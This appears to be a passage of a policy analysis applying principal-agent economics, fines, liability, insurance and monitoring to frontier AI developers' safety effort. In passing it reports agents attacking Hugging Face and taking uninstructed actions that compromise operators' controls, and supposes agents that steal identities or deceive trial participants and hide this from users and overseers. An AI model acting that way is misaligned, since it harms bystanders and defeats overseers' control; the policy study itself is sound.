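Holmstrom points out that the theorem doesn't show how valuable a signal is, so an expensive one may not be worth collecting. He discusses saving money by checking only after a bad outcome or by checking at random. Random checks suit AI developers better, because serious harm is so rare that an inspector who waited for it would hardly ever inspect. Harris and Raviv (1979) add that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is risk neutral (it cares only about average returns), because it can then bear all the risk itself. A developer could do that only if it could pay for the worst harm its model might cause.

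### What happens to the work nobody measures

Holmstrom's agent makes only one kind of effort, but a safety team has many tasks, some much easier to count than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the paper's model, the critics can be right, and a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when good measures of some tasks exist. The case for rewarding a task gets weaker as performance in competing tasks becomes harder to measure.

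Suppose a regulator rewards developers for the number of reported faults they fix. This work is useful, but the same engineers also look for unreported faults, and no one can count the faults they haven't found. Assume a team has 100 hours a week and the protection from each task equals the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1 units of protection. If the reward leads the team to spend all 100 hours fixing reported faults, protection falls to 10, even though the official figures improve. The team would have to spend 200 hours on reported faults to match the protection from the even split.

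Regulators can still use informative signals, but they should be careful about attaching large rewards to any one of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. A developer could give one team a target for fixing reported faults and have another team, on fixed pay, look for new ones.

They also find that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. Nobody can easily measure how carefully an engineer thinks about an agent's possible escape routes, but a firm can limit the agent to an approved list of websites. Anthropic took this approach in October, when it extended an internet cutoff to all its internal evaluations.

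### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer saves an amount g by making low effort, an authority detects and punishes low effort with probability q, and the penalty is F. Low effort doesn't pay if:

q × F ≥ g

In the first invented example, high effort costs $5m, so a careless developer saves $5m. If the authority catches one careless developer in ten, the penalty must be at least $50m to offset that saving. If it catches all of them, a $5m penalty could be enough, but if it catches one in a hundred, the penalty must be at least $500m. Holmstrom notes that if a check reveals effort exactly and penalties can be high, even a very small chance of a check is enough to deter carelessness.

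The penalty must be larger if the authority sometimes punishes careful developers by mistake. If this happens with probability w, taking care lowers a developer's chance of punishment by only q − w, so the condition becomes (q − w) × F ≥ g. With w at 2%, the required penalty in the example rises from $50m to $62.5m.

Three laws set very different maximums. The last column gives the chance of detection at which the maximum would deter a $5m saving:

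| Law | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | $1m per violation | Over 100% for one violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | Over 100% for one violation |
| EU AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 1.7% for a firm with a turnover of $10bn |

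A single fine under either state law cannot deter a developer from saving $5m, even if detection is certain. California would have to find and punish five separate violations for the fines to total $5m. If each violation had a 10% chance of detection, a developer would have to commit 50 before the expected fines matched the saving. The maximum European fine is large enough, though an authority may impose much less.

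The comparison is somewhat unfair to the state laws, which do not fine low effort as such. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to publish required documents, makes false statements about its risks, doesn't report a critical safety incident or breaks its own published safety framework. Some of these duties are cheap to meet. If skipping a report saves $50,000 of staff time, a 5% chance of a $1m fine is enough to deter it. But if filing the report would lose the company $20m of business, the fine is far too small. A developer can also lower its exposure by publishing a framework that promises little. A public finding that a firm broke its own rules may, however, cost it more in lost business than the fine does.

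### Checking what developers report

SB 53 mainly produces information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach after the law's first year. Developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. The hope is that this evidence will help lawmakers avoid both rushing into bad rules and waiting too long.

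The report's list of unfinished work suggests that California has made more progress on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The state still has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort the incident information it receives. Singer and colleagues also want a stronger supply of evaluators and enough reporting of serious incidents. The reporting matters because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so two incidents from 2026, the Medicare access and the Philadelphia tip, probably would not have qualified.

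Illinois, which Singer and colleagues count among the states that SB 53 inspired, adds outside audits from 2028 under its SB 315. Auditors can compare a developer's records with its promises, which the public can't do, but they see the firm only at intervals and may miss whatever staff never wrote down.

An embedded evaluator could see more. The closest example in 2026 was Anthropic's agreement with METR, which gave METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension. These terms suit an investigation, but a permanent check on effort would need access that the company can't end when it becomes inconvenient.

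Companies can withdraw voluntary access. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic signed the METR agreement one day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI. A government institute that tests only what companies hand over has no remedy when a company withholds a model.

Employees can report some of the problems that outside inspectors miss. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and no outside inspector was there to see them. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. However, whistleblowers usually know only some of the facts and take a personal risk by reporting them, so regulators can't rely on regular reports.

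The US government's most detailed guidance on these incidents is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for developers that train and test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their central term, the "SI control incident" (federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI). In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

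Several of the practices would produce the kind of signal that Holmstrom's theorem recommends. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise developers to attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, plant canaries (markers that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds), have independent auditors assess their controls, and share incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. Near-misses are especially informative because they are more common than disasters. But a careless developer has the most to hide and loses nothing by keeping quiet, so the firms that report the most may well be the most careful.

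The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the practices are written for developers and overlook their victims. He advises organisations to keep their own logs out of the agents' reach and keep them long enough to be useful when a developer's notice arrives months later.

### Privacy and reasons not to look

Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came largely from tests and training, so reading them intruded on few people. But monitoring a product in use means reading customers' conversations. If a first automated pass flagged the same 1.9% of 100 million conversations, 1.9 million would get a closer look, and nearly all of those customers would have done nothing wrong. Developers can reduce the intrusion by letting staff see only the conversations that a second automated pass also flags, but staff would then miss whatever the software misses.

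Deleting logs early protects privacy but destroys evidence. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days, and a firm that deleted its test logs after 30 days would never have found it. Long retention seems easy to justify for internal tests, because little privacy is at stake and the models often run without safeguards. The case is much less clear for customers' private conversations. Computing costs also limit how much a developer can monitor.

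Reporting duties can discourage developers from looking for problems. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* describes a case from 1977 at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, where someone had worked out how to count the coins people put into pay phones for calls that didn't go through. The manager told the group never to mention it, because regulators might make the company pay what it owed if they learned it could calculate the amount. One anecdote can't show how common such reactions are, but an AI developer could easily face the same incentive.

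SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer doesn't have to report an incident it hasn't found. A rule like this can discourage developers from looking. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer's logs contain an unnoticed incident. A search would cost $1m and find it, and disclosing it would cost $4m in lost business, so searching costs $3m on average. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders discover the incident only one time in ten, so the developer does better by not searching.

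A law could also punish firms for incidents they should have found. The developer would then face the penalty in one case out of 20, so the penalty would have to reach $60m before searching became cheaper. Requiring the search itself is easier to enforce, because an auditor can check fairly reliably whether it took place. If the auditor catches nine out of ten firms that skip the search, a penalty of about $3.3m is enough. The rule would have to specify how wide the search should be, since Anthropic's first scan was a real search of 141,000 transcripts and still missed a break-in.

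## Liability: making developers pay for harm

Liability law makes a developer compensate people its model has harmed, usually in cases the victims bring. Fines for skipping a search or a report, by contrast, apply whether or not anyone was hurt. In the earlier formula for effort, liability law raises the developer's liability share. The size of the increase depends on the legal rule, what victims can prove and how much money the developer has.

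### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to owning a tiger. In many places, the owner must compensate anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that negligence is the default in US tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to add others.

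In the earlier example, the harm was $1bn, the yearly risk was 4%/(1 + e), and the best level of effort for society was $5.3m. Under strict liability, a developer that always pays in full bears the cost of both care and harm, so it chooses $5.3m without being told to. The court has to establish that the model caused the harm and how large the harm was, but it doesn't need to know what the developer did to prevent it.

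Now suppose the rule is negligence, and the court knows that $5.3m is the right amount to spend on care and can see what the developer spent. A developer that spends this much owes nothing. If it spent less, its care and expected damages would total at least $11.6m, so it takes full care under this rule too.

The two rules differ in who pays for accidents that happen despite good care. Under strict liability the developer expects to pay $11.6m a year. Under negligence it pays $5.3m, and victims bear the remaining $6.3m of expected harm. Suppose a release would earn the developer $8m a year and benefit nobody else. Society would lose $3.6m, but under negligence the developer would still make $2.7m and go ahead. Under strict liability it would not release the model. However, if users also got $10m of benefits that they didn't pay for, the release would be worth $6.4m to society, and the developer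 still wouldn't go ahead under strict liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence partly because it takes better account of such benefits.

Negligence has a more serious weakness when courts can't see all of a developer's care. Suppose a court can see one kind of safety effort, such as installing standard filters, but not another, such as thinking carefully about an odd alert. The first $1m spent on either kind halves the risk. Society does best if the developer spends about $2.4m on each, which cuts the yearly risk from 4% to 0.34%. Under strict liability the developer does this, because both kinds of effort save it money. Under negligence it spends $2.4m on the visible kind, which is enough to avoid paying damages, and nothing on the other, so the risk is 1.17%, more than three times as high.

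Lawsuits do uncover some of the care, or lack of it, that outsiders can't see, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question staff. But courts tend to ask narrow questions about what they find. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety techniques, rather than whether anyone should have built such a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. This gives a developer that does what its rivals do a fairly good defence, even if all of them do too little.

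Some proposals still base liability on fault but require victims to prove less. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims would normally have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. When a model behaves much like a human criminal, Ramakrishnan would let the victims put their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, goes further. It would make the developer pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

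### When liability works better than regulation

In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever may have to pay. That is an advantage if they understand the risk better than a regulator does, and frontier developers usually know far more about their models than any government. But an intelligence agency may know more than a developer about which groups are trying to build weapons. Sometimes nobody knows what a new model can do, and a developer that underestimates the danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm.

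Liability gives developers less reason for care if they are likely to escape lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. If victims can prove their case for only a fifth of the harm, the developer pays for at most 20% of it, although courts could in principle make up the difference by multiplying damages by five. Victims who know which model was involved still have to show that it caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denies this and argues that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, is more optimistic because he expects AI harms to be easier to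 trace to a particular company than the harms of greenhouse gases. He is probably right, but AI harms could still be hard to trace.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because regulators have to supervise every firm every year, while courts act only after harm has occurred and somebody has sued. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, because supervising the handful of firms that build the most capable models would be fairly cheap, and lawsuits against them are already common. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Cases can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then, so courts rarely clarify the law. Strict liability would make trials somewhat simpler, because courts wouldn't have to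 decide what reasonable care was in a highly technical field.

A developer's ability to pay matters little when the developer is rich and its chatbot harms a few people, but in a catastrophe it may matter more than the other three considerations combined.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a firm with $10bn runs a model that could cause $100bn of harm. No court can collect more than the firm has, so the firm counts at most a tenth of the harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. If W is what the firm owns, it minimises:

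c(e) + p(e) × min(H, W)

If the yearly risk is 0.04%/(1 + e), the expected harm is the same as in the earlier example. The best level of effort for society is again $5.3m, but the firm spends $1m, as it would with a liability share of 10%. It also has little reason to make a possible disaster smaller, since $20bn of harm would bankrupt it just as $100bn would.

Negligence can work better than strict liability if the court can see how much care the firm took. A firm that spends $5.3m on care is not liable for damages under negligence, whereas the same spending under strict liability only makes ruin less likely. In this example, a firm with slightly more than $25bn would take full care under negligence but spend only about $2.2m under strict liability. The firm with $10bn takes too little care under either rule. Breaking the negligence standard costs it about $3m a year, including the risk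 of ruin, which is less than the $5.3m it would cost to comply.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose users chat with custom AI characters, looks like a real case of this kind. The company filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a firm keep operating while a court supervises its debts. Families had sued the company over the suicide or self-harm of their children, and Kentucky and Pennsylvania had also sued it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in early 2026 to settle several of the families' cases. In court papers, the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50m and $100m each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.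 It hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it together.

Character.AI would have too little money to pay a claim of several hundred million dollars. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company would receive $24.7m for its app and business, and another $20m from Disney for a licence to its technology. Both sales still needed a judge's approval on 3 December, when state attorneys general asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

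Yet the case only partly illustrates the theory. Character.AI was losing $8m to $9m a month, which Mint attributes to the cost of computing and staff, so the proceeds of both sales would cover only about five months of losses. The company might well have failed without the lawsuits. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", which leaves open how much the lawsuits contributed. The theory also predicts that a firm takes less care beforehand because it knows it won't be able to pay in full. The bankruptcy isn't evidence of that, but it does show that little may be left for victims by the time courts hear their claims, even when the company has 12 million users.

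### How much liability can do on its own

Weil wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance. Ramakrishnan gives it a supporting role and thinks regulation before release is urgently needed. They disagree about several premises, and neither makes the stronger case on all of them.

Weil claims that the core problem is an externality, because developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Governments can tax some externalities, such as carbon emissions, because the damage from each extra ton is fairly well known. But nobody can put a price in advance on each decision in building an AI model, so Weil would charge developers when harm occurs. Ramakrishnan agrees that the risks to others matter, but also wants the law to take account of the benefits to others. Weil answers that governments should pay for those benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than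 by excusing developers from paying for some of the harm. This is sound where officials can identify the benefits, but harder to do for a general-purpose model, whose benefits are spread over countless small tasks.

Weil's second premise is that liability needs no prior agreement about risk. A regulator must decide how dangerous AI is before writing a rule, and experts disagree widely about that. Under liability, a developer pays little if it is right about its model's safety and a lot if it is wrong. This is a strong argument for liability when the developer can afford to pay for the harm.

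Weil accepts that compensation fails for larger harms. He proposes punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, in cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10m in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, which is an expected harm of $2bn. Weil would award each participant another $20m, so that the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had money.

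But a jury would then face the same disagreement about risk. If it put the chance at 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200m, and at 2% they would be $20bn. Weil calls this a formidable challenge. His best reply is that every policy for reducing risk needs an estimate of it, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but it implies that, for catastrophes, liability only postpones the need to agree on the risk.

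Like a fine, the award also has to be larger if developers often escape it. If only one dangerous system of this kind in ten reached court, the award would have to be $20bn instead of $2bn. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly when such warning cases are unlikely. The defendant must also be able to pay, and the $44.7m from Character.AI's two sales is about 2% of $2bn. US courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In this example the multiple is 200. Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

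Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most sharply about how liability affects what developers try to find out. Weil argues that a firm facing strict liability will look for new precautions, while a firm facing regulation has little reason to do more than the rules require. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This especially worries him because society depends on developers to discover those risks, and he thinks no change in the liability rules can adequately solve the problem.

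An invented example shows where each of them is right. An investigation costs $1m and has a 10% chance of finding a fault, which would cost $5m to repair. If the fault exists and nobody repairs it, the expected harm is $50m. Under strict liability with full payment, a developer that doesn't investigate expects to pay $5m in damages. Investigating and repairing any fault costs $1.5m on average, so the developer investigates. Under negligence, a court may excuse a developer for a fault it didn't know about. If it does, the developer pays no damages, so it has no financial reason to investigate. A court could treat the failure to investigate as negligent, but there may be no customary test for a new kind of risk.

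Strict liability is therefore the best of Weil's proposals for getting developers to investigate, although, as with the extra safety test, it works only if the liability share is high enough. It does much less to encourage disclosure. A developer that publishes what it finds helps victims connect their losses to its model, so it would rather repair the fault quietly, and other developers with the same fault learn nothing. Punitive damages could make this worse, because an internal memo that put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% would be strong evidence for the plaintiffs.

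Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate properly. Weil objects that regulators know less than developers and can mostly compel only well-established practices. Ramakrishnan has the stronger case here, because outsiders can look for dangers before anyone knows the right precautions. Weil's objection has more force against detailed safety rules. Weil also accepts that liability can't address some harms, including election disinformation and the harm that follows when one company publishes a model and its rivals hurry in response.

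### Developer or deployer

When a firm uses another company's AI model and harms a client, a court has to decide which of them pays. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model in which both can take precautions that others can't see. An AI tool advises an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one that might harm somebody else. With probability ρ the tool is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is as good as a coin toss. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, and the expert can pay to check whether the advice is sound.

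If the expert is liable, she takes the possible harm into account, so she has the right incentives to choose carefully and check the tool. But the developer then has no reason to spend more on accuracy, because users can't see whether it has. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to check the tool. De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the expert liable can be desirable only if it leads her to check the tool.

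Suppose an engineer would gain $100,000 from a new design that has a 20% chance of causing $1m of harm. The design would lose $100,000 on average, so it isn't worth using without further information. If an AI tool that is reliable 60% of the time approves the design, there is a 29% chance that the approval is a hallucination, so a check that always detects hallucinations would save about $29,000 on average. If the tool is reliable 90% of the time, that chance falls to 6.5% and the check would save about $6,500. A $10,000 check is therefore worth making only for the less reliable tool. If the developer paid for all the harm and the engineer didn't care about her reputation, she wouldn't check either tool's approval.

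As a tool improves from poor to good, the best rule can therefore change from making its user pay for harm to making its developer pay. But De Chiara and colleagues show that a better tool can make matters worse if it leads experts to stop checking too early, and that better human checking can lead the developer to invest less in accuracy.

Their model describes advice that a person can check before acting on it, but AI agents often act without waiting for anyone to check. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. If the deployer can't supervise the agent, the main argument for making the deployer pay no longer applies. But the deployer still decides which accounts and systems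 the agent can use, so it should bear some liability.

Contracts can shift the cost of harm to the developer or to its business customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's new commercial terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A stranger harmed by the AI never agreed to those terms, but the terms may determine which of the two firms pays. Microsoft, by contrast, promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit the developer to investing more in avoiding the harm.

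Publishing a model's weights complicates liability further. Experts at a Congressional panel in October 2026 warned that liability is difficult to establish when several parties have modified an open model, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. US courts also typically do not hold the makers of dangerous objects strictly liable once those objects have left their control.

### Bills, cases and European law

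Senator Josh Hawley, the most active sponsor of AI liability bills in Congress, summarises his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That principle would mean strict liability, but his bills are milder. The descriptions of his bills below come from MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* and Stone's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). The European entries come from De Chiara and colleagues.

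| Law or proposal | Who pays | Main standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Reasonable safeguards for developers, recklessness for operators | Bill announced in October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Developers, and deployers that misuse AI | Product liability, such as design defects and failure to warn | Bill introduced in September 2025 |
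| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Producers, including makers of software and AI | Strict liability for defective products | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | AI operators | Fault, which courts would have presumed | Withdrawn |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced with Senator Chris Murphy, would make a developer liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. As under negligence, a court would have to judge the developer's care, so the developer would get no credit for care the court couldn't see. The words "reason to know" are useful because they would stop a developer from escaping liability merely by not testing whether its agent could hack. The bill also provides for criminal liability, and Murphy wants the heads of careless companies to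 face prison. The threat of prison would deter them even if their company could never pay for the damage. But criminal liability generally requires proof of a particular state of mind, and members of the October panel warned against inferring a developer's intent from what its agent did.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, is broader because it would classify AI systems as products. Individuals, groups of victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could all sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for harm caused by their "failure to exercise reasonable care", according to a provision quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The harm could be psychological, which matters for the chatbot cases. Reason opposes the bill, arguing that it would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI, but thought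 it unlikely to pass as written.

Courts may settle some of these questions before Congress does. In January 2026, the influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She did not sue the users. Her nine claims include negligence and strict liability for a defective design, and The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI over explicit photos* reports that she also wants punitive damages. To win on the product claims, she will have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that US courts had mostly not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. It is also unclear whether Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what others post, covers AI-generated content.

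Nine months later, the parties were still arguing about where the case belonged. xAI had sued St. Clair in Texas, claiming that her New York suit broke its terms of service, and on 20 October a federal judge there refused to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). A judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action over similar images or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). A plaintiff with less money might have given up, and every claim that a victim drops lowers the developer's liability share.

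The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, victims don't have to prove that the producer was at fault, but they still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court therefore mainly examines the product, which the victim can test, and needs to know less about how much effort the producer made. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped people whose claims fall outside product liability by presuming that the AI's operator was at fault. Now they may have to prove that a company was careless without having seen its records.

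## Insurance, safe harbours and regulatory menus

A developer that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful, and courts see only part of the care it takes. Several proposals therefore give someone else, such as an insurer, a rival or a private inspector, a stake in the developer's safety. Others let developers choose between sets of rules, hoping that risky and safe firms will choose differently. Some of these schemes mainly reveal how risky a developer is, others mainly get developers to take more care, and only a few have much chance of doing both.

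### When insurance makes a firm more careful

Insurance gives a developer less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard, but the insurer wants to keep losses down. It can test a model before agreeing to cover it, inspect the developer afterwards, charge careless firms more, exclude some risks and make the developer bear part of each loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

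Compulsory insurance could raise a firm's spending on care or eliminate it, depending on how much of that care the insurer sees. In the earlier example, a firm with $10bn has a model that could cause $100bn of harm. Without insurance, it spends $1m a year on care, while the best amount for society is $5.3m. Suppose the law makes it insure the whole $100bn, at a premium equal to the expected loss. If the insurer sees all of the firm's care and adjusts the premium to match, the firm spends $5.3m. If the insurer sees none of it, care doesn't lower the premium, so the firm spends nothing on care and pays $40m a year for its cover.

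Insurance leads the firm to take more care than it would uninsured if the premium falls by more than 10 cents for every dollar that care takes off the expected loss. An insurer could achieve that with fairly crude inspections. The threshold is low because the uninsured firm ignores nine tenths of the harm. For a firm that could pay for all the harm itself, the threshold would be a full dollar, and insurance could at best match the care that strict liability already induces.

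Trout's first condition is therefore that developers already take too little care for some other reason. Besides inability to pay, he points to the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, the hope of a government bailout and the overconfidence of start-up founders. He expects these problems to be worst for rare disasters that harm strangers rather than customers.

The insurer must also have good reason to prevent accidents. Insurers put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get much more attention. Mutual insurers, which belong to the firms they insure, have the best record of preventing losses. Clear and strict liability also helps, because an insurer can otherwise save money by hiring better lawyers. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers helped clients hire lawyers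 who concealed damaging information. Under negligence rules, an insurer that covers a whole industry might even prefer the industry's standards to stay low, since courts often judge a firm by what its peers do.

### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Trout compares two ways in which a government could make AI companies buy cover:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
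| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for risks such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Highly rated insurers, but not a subsidiary that insures only its parent |

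He expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would compete for a new market, sell limited cover and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would do little to change their incentives. Under the narrow version, insurers would have to model the risk and inspect the developers before anything went wrong, because the first large claim might ruin them.

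But nobody currently sells such cover. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and that the market would probably fail for policies much above $500m. At 10%, cover of $2bn would cost a developer $200m a year. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if they didn't. Either would probably be a monopoly, which he considers an advantage because a monopoly keeps more of the benefit of any safety research it pays for.

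The firm in the example could pay $2bn itself, so a $2bn policy would do nothing about the $90bn it can't pay. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and from a premium that makes managers think about disasters every year. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, gives some support to this view in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He argues that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to put such risks out of their minds. He suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's as a possible long-term answer.

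### What nuclear and cyber insurance show

In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. A 1957 law required them to buy insurance, clarified who would be liable and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those with worse ratings. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the official regulator's findings.

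The nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. In 1992 the official regulator looked back at actual events, and the insurers' estimate proved more accurate. But the insurers cap their losses, and the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957.

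Cyber insurers have a good record of estimating total losses. Two large attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3bn, yet claims that year were 32.4% of premiums, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the unexpected effects of the pandemic. However, many policies exclude catastrophes, and an accurate estimate of total losses doesn't mean that each client pays the right price. An insurer could break even by charging careful and careless clients the same, in which case taking care wouldn't lower a client's premium.

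Both cases are evidence about pricing, but neither shows that insurance led to fewer accidents. Trout has some evidence from elsewhere that it can. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, although they were already safer than average. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces catastrophic spills more reliably than routine pollution.

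Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few firms and possibly enormous losses, which should make inspection worthwhile. But a developer may alter its model every few weeks, much faster than a reactor changes, so an insurer would need to repeat its tests and inspections often for its premiums to reflect either the model's type or the developer's current effort. Trout also thinks insurers struggle with deliberate crime, a serious limitation when much of the danger comes from people misusing models.

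### Making rivals share the bill

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier firm causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the others should cover the rest. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated by a formula that might include its computing power and its revenue from AI. Friedman models the scheme on the associations through which American insurers cover the debts of failed competitors.

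Friedman expects the firms to watch one another, share safety techniques or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He also thinks the scheme would weaken the race between them, since a firm would have less to gain from a rival's carelessness. Victims of a catastrophe would get more money even without these effects.

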